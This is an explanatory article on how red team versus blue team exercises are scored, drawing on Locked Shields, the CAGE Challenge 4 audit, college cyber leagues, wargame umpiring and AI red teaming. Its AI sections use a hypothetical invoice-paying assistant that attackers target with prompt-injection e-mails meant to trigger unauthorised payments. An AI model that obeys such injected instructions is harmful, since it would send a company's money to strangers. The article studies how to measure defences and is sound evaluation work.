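# Scoring red team versus blue team exercises on AI systems so that results predict real robustness

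## What a red team versus blue team exercise can measure

A red team versus blue team exercise is a staged contest in which the red team attacks a system and the blue team defends it while keeping it working. The system has traditionally been a computer network but is increasingly an AI system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, describes the red team as a group authorized to imitate a real adversary. The blue team typically defends over a significant period, in realistic working conditions, under rules monitored by a neutral group called the white team. According to NIST's *white team* entry, this group enforces the rules, helps choose the metrics, scores the teams and usually writes up the lessons afterwards, so the same people often set the metrics and apply them. An umpire is anyone who decides what an action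 in the exercise achieved. For attacks on AI systems, the umpire is usually called a judge and is often a program.

The formats differ in what can be counted. In a live cyber exercise, both teams work in real time on real machines or realistic copies of them. Locked Shields, the largest, sets 16 teams against about 8,000 attacks in two days, according to *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), an announcement by its organiser, the NATO-affiliated centre CCDCOE. In a capture-the-flag contest, organisers hide flags, usually random strings of characters, inside security challenges, and teams score by finding them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes two common types in *Capture-The-Flag Competitions*. In the Jeopardy type, teams solve separate puzzles and nobody defends anything. In the Attack-Defence type, each team protects its own machines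 while breaking into those of the others, and ENISA considers this type better for training professionals.

Players in a wargame usually don't break into real systems. They decide what they would do, and an umpire, a rulebook or a computer model determines what happens next, including whether an attack succeeds. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) calls this step adjudication.

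AI red teaming is the newest and least settled of these formats. The working definition in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled setting and together with the developer, but researchers disagree on its scope and on how to assess the results. Often there is no blue team. The attackers send in prompts or documents and nobody responds or changes the developer's safeguards, so the test measures only those safeguards. Other versions have active defenders. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents played both sides of 23 contests, and the most common result was a 200–200 draw in which neither side captured a flag. When defenders take part, the result also depends on who is monitoring the logs and how much ordinary work they disrupt while responding.

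### An assistant that can pay bills

For example, a company might give its accounts department an AI assistant that reads incoming e-mail, matches invoices to orders, drafts replies, and can pay suppliers from the company's bank account. The red team tries to get the assistant to make a payment that nobody at the company authorised. Its members can send e-mail to the company like anyone else, but they have no password and no inside help. Their obvious move is prompt injection, which here means sending an e-mail with instructions that they hope the assistant will follow. The blue team is the company's security staff, who can read the assistant's logs, hold a suspicious payment, tighten the filters, or switch the payment tool off, but genuine suppliers still expect to be paid on time.

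That description covers most of a threat model, which states who attacks, what they want, and what access and resources they have. It still lacks the attack budget, meaning the time, money and number of attempts the attackers may use. A red team with one afternoon tests the defence against casual fraud. The same number of stolen payments would suggest a stronger defence if the team had three months and a copy of the assistant to practise on.

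### Training, searching and measuring

A company could run a red team versus blue team exercise to train its security staff, find flaws in an AI assistant, or measure the assistant's robustness. One exercise can serve all three purposes to some degree, but its score is usually not useful for all of them.

A training exercise should give the defenders plenty to respond to. If the organisers deliberately let some attacks past the e-mail filter so that staff have something to investigate, the number of stolen payments partly reflects that decision. The thousands of attacks in the two days of Locked Shields are good practice, but they are not a forecast of an ordinary week. The European Central Bank avoids this problem in TIBER-EU, its framework for red team tests of banks, by not grading the tests, whose outcome it describes as "not a pass or fail". The bank's defenders get no warning, and the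 aim is for the bank to learn its strengths and weaknesses.

A red team looking for flaws goes where it expects weakness and drops whatever seems unpromising. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use of AI red teaming as a type of "existence proof" that produces real examples of bad behaviour, some of a kind nobody had thought to look for, without trying to quantify them. One e-mail that makes the assistant pay a stranger is enough for the company to act on. The number of such e-mails is much harder to interpret. If the red team found four last year and eleven this year, the assistant may have got worse, the red team may have got better, or its contract may have been longer.

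Measuring robustness means finding out how well the system resists attackers at a stated level of effort. The red team has to run comparable attacks on the old and new versions, record its failures as carefully as its successes, and keep going after an attack first succeeds. This work is repetitive and may reveal nothing new. NIST's glossary entry *red team exercise* says such an exercise provides "a comprehensive assessment" of security capability, but one designed mainly to teach is unlikely to provide that.

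In a 1966 US Naval War College text, Francis McHugh wrote that a wargame can give commanders experience in making decisions or information for making them, and advised designers to choose one as the main objective. The UK Ministry of Defence repeats this advice. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* warns that wargames are not reproducible, because no two groups of players decide alike, and that nobody should use them alone to predict likely outcomes or validate a plan. Much the same limits apply to a company that runs a single live exercise with one red team.

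### From event to claim

A result such as "the assistant resisted 97% of attacks" can mislead through an error at any of four steps: running the exercise, having a judge record what happened, turning the records into a score, and concluding from the score how the assistant will fare in real use.

A judge that reads only the assistant's replies can record the wrong result. It will log a successful attack if the assistant writes "payment sent" when no money has moved, and miss one if the assistant writes a polite refusal after scheduling the transfer. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true criterion of success, which an expert with all the facts would apply, from the judge that stands in for it during the test, often very imperfectly. In the payments case, the judge can easily avoid these errors by checking the bank ledger, but many AI harms leave no such record.

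Adding up the points gets less scrutiny than any other step, perhaps because it looks like simple arithmetic. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated company network on which researchers compare AI defenders. A defender loses points when simulated users lose work or cannot reach services, and when the attacker completes damaging actions. The simulator also deducts one point every time a defender orders a machine restored from a clean image, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. For KEEP, one of the field's two reference defenders, this penalty made up 41.4% of all points lost.

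The charge applies even when the simulator discards the order because the defender is still busy with its previous action. The other reference defender, H-MARL Expert, has a check that stops it from sending such orders. When Rice and colleagues switched the check off, the defender's loss roughly doubled, rising by 146 points per episode, even though the actions carried out on the network, and therefore the network's security, were the same at every step.

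The same audit also shows poor reliability, meaning that repeating a measurement can give a different score. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and the standard evaluation does not fix that randomness. Two runs of an identical defender on the same 100 simulated episodes could differ by up to 14.9 points on average, while the top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard are 4.65 points apart.

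More runs would fix that problem but would not improve validity, the extent to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a test that defines bad behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". Every judge would agree on every reply and the score would barely change between runs, but it would not measure safety. They regard validity as the more serious weakness in current AI red teaming, and the CAGE audit suggests that the concern also applies to cyber defence.

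The last step is to draw a conclusion, which can be one of several kinds of claim. "Six of 200 attacks produced a payment" describes the exercise. "Outsiders with a day to spend would succeed about 3% of the time" is an inference about attacks that nobody has run. "The assistant is safe enough to pay invoices" is an evaluation, which depends on how large the payments are and whether the bank can reverse them. Chouldechova and colleagues draw these distinctions from medical trials, where the survival rate among patients in a study is evidence about patients in general, but longer survival may still not make a treatment better if it has side effects. The estimand is the real-world quantity that a measured number is meant to estimate. For the assistant, it might be the probability that an outsider who can only send e-mail obtains an unauthorised payment within one working day. Writing down the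 estimand before the exercise starts takes a few minutes and reveals that many scores don't estimate anything in particular.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that test results carry over to deployment only if the test has enough trials to separate a real difference from chance, its inputs represent those the system will meet in use, and resistance to the tested attacks extends to untested ones. Kaur adds that a harm rate never depends on the model alone, but also on the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method. Even a perfect result puts no upper limit on harm in deployment unless something links the test cases to real ones. For example, the assistant might reject every crude fake invoice the red team sends, while real fraudsters reply inside existing conversations with suppliers. Testing more fake invoices would reduce the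 statistical margin of error but wouldn't show how the assistant handles those replies.

### What changes when the target is an AI system

Red teams have attacked ordinary networks for decades, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of that tradition. Its central point is that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI. Someone who wants money from the company may find it easier to steal a clerk's password than to outwit the assistant, and a test of the model alone would miss that weakness. The paper also calls for AI red teams to adopt the older field's explicit threat models based on real adversaries, written rules of engagement that fix the scope in advance, and agreed procedures for disclosing flaws.

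The evidence that the AI and cyber red teaming communities work separately comes from a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the preparatory stages that cyber teams treat as routine, such as scanning a system for weak points. A count of publications cannot establish that a merged team would find more weaknesses or measure robustness better.

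Some researchers argue that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bug bounties, and that cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that an attacker still takes the easiest route, and that individually secure components can combine into an insecure system. Their case is persuasive on the choice of threat model and the boundaries of the test, but it settles less about scoring, because AI targets violate some assumptions that scorers of network exercises can usually make.

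A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that works once may not work again, and an e-mail that fails on Monday may succeed on Tuesday with no change to the assistant. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which *p* is 1% and *K* is 392, which makes the chance 98%. The same weakness can therefore seem negligible or almost certain to be exploited, depending on how many attempts the rules allow. An attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved, means little without that number.

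Success is also harder to define than in an exercise where the red team has to capture a flag. An unauthorised payment by the assistant to a stranger clearly counts. But sensible judges could disagree about whether the red team has succeeded if the assistant pays a genuine supplier three weeks early because a forged e-mail asked it to, or prepares a fraudulent payment and leaves it for a clerk to approve. For harms such as stereotyping or hate speech, people disagree about what the terms mean, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that AI red teaming studies seldom define success precisely.

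An exercise can also measure how well the blue team repairs flaws. A small code change often removes an ordinary software flaw, and a scorer can reasonably credit the blue team with closing it. But many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues cite adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that make an image classifier go wrong, on which a decade of research has brought little progress. Cybersecurity has a few such flaws too, such as Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors, and the industry responds by blocking known exploits and making new ones harder to develop. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with reports that treat an unpatchable weakness as a class and each working attack as one instance of it. If the blue team blocks the exact wording of a malicious e-mail, it has dealt with one instance. If the scorer then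 records the flaw as closed, the defenders get credit for security that a reworded e-mail may undo.

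## How points are counted in live cyber exercises

Organisers of large cyber exercises rarely publish much about how they award points. Locked Shields is an exception, because people who helped run it have written about its scoring. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) describes the software that checks whether each team's systems still work. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, 2022) covers the scoring as a whole.

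The blue teams play rapid-response units helping Berylia, a fictional island country, against cyber attacks from its neighbour Crimsonia. Each team defends its own copy of the same networks, which range from office computers to industrial control systems, and has one day to study them before the attacks begin. Ottis (2024) writes in *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises* that the red team follows a campaign plan with timed objectives, and that blue teams may not attack back or disconnect their systems from the network.

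### From a starting budget to a final score

Every blue team starts with a budget of points and loses some whenever one of its services fails a check. Mäses and colleagues point out that starting at zero and adding points for each passed check would be mathematically equivalent, but cite studies suggesting that a possible loss motivates people more than a possible gain. Technical work usually accounts for 65–75% of the score and non-technical work for the rest. The organisers set the exact weights each year.

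The largest technical categories are uptime and attacks. Part of the uptime score, called availability, comes from automated checks. In 2018 each of the 22 blue teams ran 1,425 services on 140 machines. The scoring software tested every service at least once a minute, for a total of 34 million checks over 16 hours of play. A typical check requests a web page and confirms that the right content comes back.

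A user simulation team tests the other part, usability, by playing the ordinary users of Berylia's systems and regularly working through a list of tasks those users should be able to do. When a task fails, the simulated user opens a support ticket, and the blue team loses more points the longer the ticket stays open. These human checks also help catch fake services that a blue team has built only to pass the software's checks.

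Blue teams lose points when the red team breaks into web applications, networks or users' computers. Ottis gives stealing a flag and defacing a website as examples. Many attacks on users' computers need someone to open a malicious file, so the red team asks a simulated user to open it, as if the trick had worked. The score therefore measures how well the blue team contains an attack after the click, not how many employees would have clicked. A payments exercise run the same way would have the assistant always obey the malicious e-mail, and would test only whether the security staff stop the transfer.

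For the forensics score, specialists search evidence files for traces of an intruder and submit their answers to a system that marks most of them automatically. Human graders assess the non-technical work. In each of the four attack phases, a team submits one situation report for its commanders and one report on the attackers and their methods. Its lawyers answer questions about the legal consequences of the incidents, and its media staff post on simulated social networks and sometimes give live interviews.

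The organisers also deduct points when a team resets a machine to its original state, and they can give special bonuses and penalties. For example, a team might get a bonus if it lost points because of a fault in the exercise's infrastructure.

### Why uptime counts as much as security

A defender can protect a server from every remote attack by switching it off. In the payments example, the blue team could prevent all fraud by disabling the payment tool, and it would get full marks if only stolen payments counted. To discourage this, the organisers of Locked Shields make the total points for uptime equal to the total for attacks. Mäses and colleagues say the uptime total should be at least as large as the attack total.

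The red team usually steals or alters data first and attacks availability only at the very end. The blue team therefore causes most of the lost uptime itself, typically through overly strict protective measures, so the uptime score largely measures the side effects of defence. Pihelgas (2026), writing about the final rehearsal for that year's exercise, lists avoiding self-inflicted outages among the skills that defenders develop by coming back each year.

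Equal weights do not fully distinguish a well-defended machine from one that is offline. An attack on a machine that is already offline fails, so the blue team keeps its attack points as if it had defended the machine well. In the 2019 paper, Pihelgas proposed comparing the red team's reports with the uptime records to find such cases, which at the time required manual analysis.

The organisers chose the weights to influence how teams behave. That makes sense in a training exercise, but it is no evidence that losing all uptime would harm a real country as much as losing every contest with an attacker. A company that wants its score to reflect risk would have to base its weights on what outages and thefts cost.

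### What an outage costs

Until 2021, Locked Shields used an exponential curve to turn uptime into points. If a service was worth *W* points and worked for a fraction *U* of the exercise, the team received *W*<sup>*U*</sup> points. A service worth 1,000 points earned all of them at 100% uptime, about 501 at 90%, 251 at 80% and 32 at 50%. Over 16 hours, 90% uptime means 96 minutes of downtime, which lost the team about as many points as it would have lost if the service had also been down for the remaining 14 hours. Pihelgas justifies this severity by the standards of commercial IT, where operators often aim for 99.9% uptime, or less than a minute and a half of downtime a day.

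One side effect of the formula is that importance counts twice, since a more valuable service also loses a larger share of its points for the same outage. At 90% uptime, a service worth 100 points keeps 63% of them, while one worth 1,000 keeps 50%. The formula also favours teams whose outages fall on a single service. Two 1,000-point services earn 1,002 points between them if both have 90% uptime, but 1,251 if one has 100% and the other 80%, although the total downtime is the same.

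In 2021 the organisers switched to Richards' curve, an S-shaped generalised logistic function. The choice reflects a hypothesis that users hardly mind a short outage, then quickly lose patience, and eventually stop caring whether a nearly useless service works 5% or 10% of the time. Mäses and colleagues say this hypothesis needs more research.

The first few minutes of an outage lose a team the most points on the exponential curve and very few on the S-shaped one. A team with the same record could therefore get quite different availability scores before and after the change, so differences between years may partly reflect the new formula. A single curve is also unlikely to suit every service. Few suppliers would notice an invoice paid ten minutes late, but ten minutes without air defence could be disastrous.

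### Grades, explanations and complaints

Scores for reports and legal work used to mix the quality of an answer with the importance of the task. In an example from Mäses and colleagues, a team with 1,600 points out of a possible 3,200 has done much worse than one with 350 out of 360, despite its higher raw score. Graders now mark each aspect of a task from 0 to 12, and software multiplies the grade by the importance of the task. The 12-point scale was a compromise between graders who wanted different numbers of levels. Those who want three can use 0, 6 and 12, and those who want four can use 0, 4, 8 and 12. Organisers can examine the grades on their own to distinguish a team that writes poor reports from one that neglected the most valuable task.

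Scoring by deadline can also lump different failings together. The easiest rule is to give a late report zero, but the score then doesn't show whether the team misunderstood the incident or was ten minutes late because it was restoring a service. Mäses and colleagues suggest allowing a period of tolerance and giving fewer points to a report submitted much too early, because its information may be out of date when commanders need it.

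A 2022 survey of participants received 238 blue team responses, a response rate of about 10%. Of all respondents, 93% would recommend the exercise to colleagues. In reply to an open question about what had not met their expectations, only 13% of the blue team respondents commented on scoring. Mäses and colleagues classified 42% of these comments as concerning clarity or transparency, 26% as concerning feedback or the justification of scores, and 16% as concerning technical problems. One respondent complained that "this is supposed to be a training exercise, not a game to be scored".

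The percentages for the themes add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of the comments on scoring, which came from about 31 people. If so, 42% is about 13 of the thousands of people who took part. The survey points to a plausible problem but cannot show how common it is.

*Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026), a master's thesis that uses interviews and official scores to study the 2024 exercise, provides some support. Members of the winning team, who had less reason than most to resent the scoring, told Tammsoo that the grading of reports was subjective and that the feedback did not consistently explain how to improve.

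The organisers keep some details of the scoring private so that they can deal with loopholes and unexpected events. In 2021 they also tried to concentrate on individual feedback and not share the overall ranking, but most teams posted their totals in the general chat, so anyone could work out the ranking.

The organisers changed the scoring again in 2025. NATO CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) mentions "a redesigned scoring system rewarding collaboration and resilience" but gives no weights or formulas. Public accounts of the 2026 exercise mostly concern placings. LMT, whose staff were on the winning team, reports who came first in *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026), but the article gives little insight into what the winners did better. The 2022 account therefore remains the most useful public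 guide to the scoring, but its weights may no longer apply.

### How a college competition does it

NECCDL, a cyber defence league for American college students, has a simpler scheme. Half of the available points come from automated service checks and half from business tasks, such as a work order from a simulated manager. Teams gain points for passed checks but lose none for failed ones. The red team's successes can remove up to half of the total available. For example, if 100 points are available, a team that earns 40 for services and 35 for tasks, then loses 30 to the red team, finishes with 45.

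The maximum deduction for attacks equals the maximum score for services, so a team cannot gain by unplugging everything. The equal weights in Locked Shields give the same protection. But the limit on attack deductions means that once the red team has taken 50 points, further break-ins don't lower the score, and a seriously compromised team can receive the same deduction as one that has lost control of every machine. Such a limit may keep struggling students from giving up, but it removes information about the weakest defences.

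Students can recover some of the points they lose to the red team by writing an accurate incident report with good evidence, but they can lose more points for a very poor one. ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide* gives point values for a similar contest at Iowa State University. The blue team loses 100 points for each flag that the red team captures or plants, and can recover up to 50 of them by describing exactly how the attackers got in and how it will prevent a repeat. A team that loses ten flags and explains all of them perfectly is down 500 points, the same as a team that loses five and explains none. The rule suits teaching, because working out what went wrong is much of what students are there to learn. But it makes the score a misleading measure of robustness, since the first team suffered twice as many successful attacks as the second.

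### What a total hides

Any total score depends on the weights chosen for its parts. Suppose two blue teams defend the payments assistant, each scored out of 100 for uptime and for defence. Team X lets most payments through quickly and scores 90 for uptime but 50 for defence. Team Y holds anything that looks odd and scores 55 for uptime and 85 for defence.

With equal weights, both teams score 70. If uptime counts for 60% and defence for 40%, X wins by 74 to 67. With the weights reversed, Y wins by 73 to 66. If uptime has weight *w* and defence has weight 1 − *w*, X's lead is 70*w* − 35 points, so moving ten percentage points of weight from defence to uptime raises X's margin over Y by seven points, even though neither team has done anything differently.

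The tie at 70 is the least informative result because it makes the teams look interchangeable. A company might prefer X if its bank can reverse fraudulent transfers but its suppliers stop deliveries when payments are late. A company that can never recover a stolen payment would probably want Y. Managers can make that choice from the two separate scores but not from the total.

In real exercises, too, a total score can hide a team's strengths and weaknesses. Mäses and colleagues compare three Locked Shields teams with very similar totals. Two kept their services running well but were less successful at containing attacks. The third was much better at stopping the red team but had less uptime, probably because of its own defensive measures. In 2026 Spain's team came 12th of 16 overall but first for usability, according to EMAD's *Spain achieves its strategic objectives in the 'Locked Shields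 2026' exercise* (2026), an announcement by the country's defence staff.

Tammsoo gives the category scores of four anonymous teams from 2024, two of which finished close together:

| Category | Team F | Team H |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lost to attacks | −6,361 | −9,610 |
| Uptime (availability and usability) | 25,488 | 23,319 |
| Forensics | 6,210 | 8,406 |
| Situation and threat reports | 14,714 | 13,782 |
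| Legal tasks | 9,511 | 14,505 |
| Strategic communications | 4,789 | 4,667 |
| Machine resets | −350 | 0 |
| Published total | 54,003 | 55,069 |

Team H finished 1,066 points ahead of team F, although it lost about 50% more points to attacks and also did worse on uptime. It made up the difference mainly on legal tasks, where it led by almost 5,000 points, and on forensics. If the legal tasks had been worth a quarter less, team F would have finished ahead. A government assembling a team for a real crisis might well want team H's lawyers, but anyone who used the totals to decide whose network defence to copy would choose the wrong team.

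The official weights are also a poor guide to which categories decide the ranking, because a category separates teams only as much as their scores on it differ. Availability brought in more points than any other category in 2024, but the four teams' scores on it were within 1,555 points of one another. Their scores for legal tasks were spread over 4,994 points. So even if technical work makes up 65–75% of the available points, it may have much less influence than that on who wins. These are only four of the 18 teams, and their members agreed to be interviewed, so the spread across the whole exercise may have been different.

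Small adjustments can also matter when totals are close. Mäses and colleagues say that machine resets and special bonuses and penalties have minimal effect on the result. The 2024 figures support this for resets. Team F was deducted 350 points for them, a far smaller share of the points lost than the restore penalty took in the CAGE audit. The special points had more effect near the top of the table. The winner, team P, received a penalty of 425 points, while team J, which finished in the top three, received a bonus of 167. These adjustments, made at the organisers' discretion, did not change the order, but they halved P's lead over J from 1,118 points to 526.

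Reporting a profile, the list of uncombined category scores, avoids most of these problems. If one team scores at least as well as another in every category, no choice of weights can reverse their order. Otherwise, a scorer can report how much the weights would have to change to alter the order, as with the legal tasks of teams F and H. Readers with different priorities can also apply their own weights, which they cannot do with only the total.

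Even a profile does not make two teams fully comparable. Locked Shields gives all blue teams the same starting conditions, but Mäses and colleagues admit that the red team cannot treat them equally, because some of its members are more experienced and can carry out more sophisticated attacks. Workshops before the exercise reduce these differences but do not remove them. A blue team with a low attack score may therefore have had a weak defence or a strong attacker. Organisers could separate the two by having each attacker face several blue teams and estimating how much damage that attacker usually does.

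The categories also affect one another. Mäses and colleagues give the example of a team that defends its network well enough to avoid a crisis, and therefore has fewer chances to show how well it communicates in one. Teams also differ in size. In 2024, team H reported about 240 members and team F reported 118. Dan Ungureanu, the director of the 2025 exercise, said in SecurityWeek's *From 60 to 4,000* (2025) that a high score should not be treated as a direct measure of a country's readiness, because teams change their membership and goals from year to year and a short exercise cannot fully account for a country's own infrastructure or long-term capabilities.

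## How umpires decide outcomes in wargames, and how far they agree

In Locked Shields, software can check whether a service still works, but in a wargame an umpire usually decides the outcome. A wargame's success rate therefore depends on the umpire's rulings, and another umpire might have ruled differently.

### Rules, judgement and mixtures of the two

Wargamers have argued for two centuries about how much freedom umpires should have. In Kriegsspiel, which Prussian officers played from the 1820s, umpires used tables to work out losses from musket or cannon fire. According to *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016), the original tables gave fixed casualties, but *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes umpires using tables and dice. The rule book grew to cover logistics and special circumstances, and by the 1870s many umpires had turned to their own judgement because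 the rules were too slow. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) links the spread of these looser methods to wargaming's popularity after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870.

All these methods are still used. In rigid adjudication, written rules or a computer model determine the outcome. Every umpire who applies them correctly reaches the same result, but the rules don't cover actions that their author did not foresee. In free adjudication, experts decide from their own knowledge. They can rule on anything, but they are slower and may be biased. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts with the result from the rules and can change it. Turnitsa warns that this can take even longer, because the staff have to operate the system as well as discuss its results.

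Players can also take part in the ruling. In a matrix game, they argue about why an action should succeed or fail, the umpire uses their arguments to estimate the probability of success, and a die roll decides the outcome.

A rule-based method can be deterministic or random. If 100 shells each have a 25% chance of hitting, a deterministic rule always gives 25 hits, while a random rule gives a number that varies, so players have to cope with bad luck.

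### One cyber attack, several outcomes

Suppose Red attacks the software that schedules fuel deliveries to a Blue armoured brigade. Under rigid rules, the umpire looks up Red's access and Blue's defences in a table and finds a 60% chance of a five-day outage. A deterministic umpire uses the average and rules that the system is down for three days. A random umpire rolls a 20-sided die and rules that it is down for five days on a roll of 9 or more, and otherwise not at all. The average is the same, but the games may go very differently, because the brigade might keep moving through a three-day shortage and stop in a five-day one. A three-day outage also isn't one of the possible outcomes in the table.

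Under free adjudication, a logistics officer might say that Blue's clerks would switch to telephones and paper within a day, while a network specialist might expect repairs to take a week. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire might start with five days, then reduce this to two because Blue kept a printed schedule. In a matrix game, Red might point to a stolen password and Blue to its offline backups. If the umpire then gives Red a 70% chance of success, Red rolls dice, and a failed roll means that nothing happens. Blue could therefore lose anything from no deliveries to a week of them from the same attack.

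Cyber attacks are among the hardest actions to adjudicate because umpires have little experience or data to draw on. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that common methods become unreliable on such new problems, and gives information warfare as an example. An article on CIMSEC, a maritime security website, describes cyber warfare as so complex and poorly understood that a game may have to deal with it through discussion alone. The 60% in the example would probably be a guess, and putting it in a table would make the rulings more consistent but no more accurate.

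### Experts against experts

The US Naval War College brought together about 40 wargamers in February 2022 to compare methods of adjudication. Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022) summarise the talks in *War Gaming Research Forum*. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication in the college's wargaming department, described what he called "SME-on-SME violence" (an SME is a subject matter expert).

The players are experts too, but they see only part of the battle. When a ruling contradicts their expectations, they tend to conclude that the umpires don't know what they are doing, and some lose interest in the game. The umpires' experts also argue with one another. Pellegrino's explanation is that in free adjudication each expert follows rules built from personal experience, and few have experience of the kind of war being played. For example, he doubted that anyone could really tell him how to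 repel 20 bombers at sea.

Umpires also have little time. In one large game, Global 14B, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. The college typically plays two moves a day, which leaves about two hours to adjudicate each move, and sorting the orders can take a third of that. A single group that took 683 orders one by one in the remaining 80 minutes would have seven seconds for each. The college divides the work among specialists, so each order gets more time than that, but they still can't debate every one. Playing one move a day gives them longer but, Pellegrino warned, risks tiring both players and experts. The Navy Warfare Development Command plays over e-mail and gives its umpires two weeks per move, though its games normally last only two to four moves.

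Jeff Appleget of the Naval Postgraduate School said that a panel of experts who cannot agree quickly can ruin a game's timetable, and advised organisers to test the panel in a rehearsal. When a group decides by consensus, the loudest person may decide the outcome unless the facilitator is strong. Jeremy Sepinsky, lead wargame designer at the research organisation CNA, was more optimistic, arguing that experts debate, compromise and arrive at plausible outcomes, which deserve more confidence when more experts take part and know the subject well. That seems reasonable, but a compromise hides the original disagreement, and a second panel might reach a different one.

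Many of the speakers thought people worry too much about rulings. Pellegrino said people should concentrate on the players' decisions instead of the adjudicated result. Sepinsky argued that better combat models add little accuracy, because people are poor at predicting what they would do in a real war. Philip Dupree of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory and Reid Pauly, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, warned against using wargames to predict, and NATO's handbook gives the same warning.

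This is good advice about what to learn from a wargame, but players respond to what the umpire tells them, so their decisions are hard to separate from the umpire's rulings. In the archives of Cold War games, Pauly found very few in which players used nuclear weapons. In one of them, a team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a nuclear strike as a contingency plan and never got the chance to order it. A member of the audience suggested that the way the game was run may have produced the strike, because drafting such a plan is much easier than ordering it. A researcher who recorded the strike as the players' decision would be attributing to them something the umpire partly decided.

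The same caution applies to a tabletop version of the payments exercise. If the security staff don't know whom to call at the bank, the company has learned something useful whatever the umpire decides next. But a result such as "the bank recovered four of the six payments" would only be the umpire's opinion of what the bank would do.

### Rank, sponsors and changes in mid-game

The best-known story of an overruled umpire comes from Japan's rehearsals for the battle of Midway in 1942. Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, two former Japanese naval officers, tell it in their 1955 book *Midway*. Okumiya, acting as an umpire, rolled dice for an attack by American land-based bombers and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking the aircraft carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, reduced the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. *Kaga* sank, but reappeared in the next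 part of the game. American aircraft sank both ships in the real battle the following month.

The battle gives only limited support to the usual reading of this story, that officers ignored a warning. Aircraft from Midway did not hit any Japanese carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. Ugaki's three hits were therefore a better estimate of what land-based bombers would achieve than Okumiya's nine. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully also show in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that Fuchida is unreliable about important parts of the battle, including his claim that the Japanese carriers were minutes away from launching their own attack. That does not disprove the story about the dice, which Okumiya told as a participant.

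Even so, Ugaki's procedure was poor. By the book's account he changed the number arbitrarily, and bringing *Kaga* back meant nobody had to plan the next operation without it. Controllers likewise refloated sunken ships in Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US exercise. An umpire sometimes has good reason to override a result, and Turnitsa favours systems that let referees accept, modify or ignore the computer's results. The record should then include the original result, the change and the reason, so analysts can count how often the changes helped each side.

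Replaying the disputed move also has a drawback. OpAnalytics' *Adjudication*, a set of notes for wargaming courses in Australia, points out that players remember what happened the first time. Someone who got into trouble by attacking too boldly may be more careful in the replay, so the second result reflects a different decision as well as a different ruling.

Senior people also put pressure on those who run modern wargames. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) recalls watching a senior officer and a sponsor's representative force changes to the design of a major game while it was under way, despite the director's objections. The analysts could not relate what they had learned before the change to what they learned afterwards. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team of players redesigned the game during play. Both cases concern game design rather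 than individual rulings, but an umpire would probably find it just as hard to refuse such people.

The sponsor, who usually pays for the game, may want a particular answer. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), a working group of experienced wargamers recommended that sponsors neither adjudicate nor play on the blue team, and that an independent board review the whole game, including the adjudication. The group also wanted umpires to follow written rules that the sponsor had approved. Approving rules in advance is safer than ruling during play, because the sponsor knows less about which side a rule will help.

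Organisers also cannot easily check whether an umpire is competent. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), an audit for the US Congress, found that no US military service had a standard wargaming curriculum or a professional qualification for wargamers. One official described an outside provider that knew too little about certain underwater capabilities to judge moves properly. Officials at a military command suspected that an aerospace contractor had used a wargame to promote systems it was selling. GAO recommended that the services evaluate the costs and benefits of standard education and qualifications, and the Department of Defense agreed. Training might reduce some of these failures, but it would not show whether two trained umpires reach the same rulings.

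### How to measure agreement

The way to find out is to have two umpires rule on the same actions without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they do this for 100 cyber attacks and get these results:

| | Umpire B: success | Umpire B: failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Umpire A: success | 60 | 10 |
| Umpire A: failure | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 cases, which sounds good. But each umpire calls 70 attacks successful, so they would often agree even if they had assigned their rulings at random. Both would say "success" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "failure" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, which makes 58% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

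κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These umpires achieve about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

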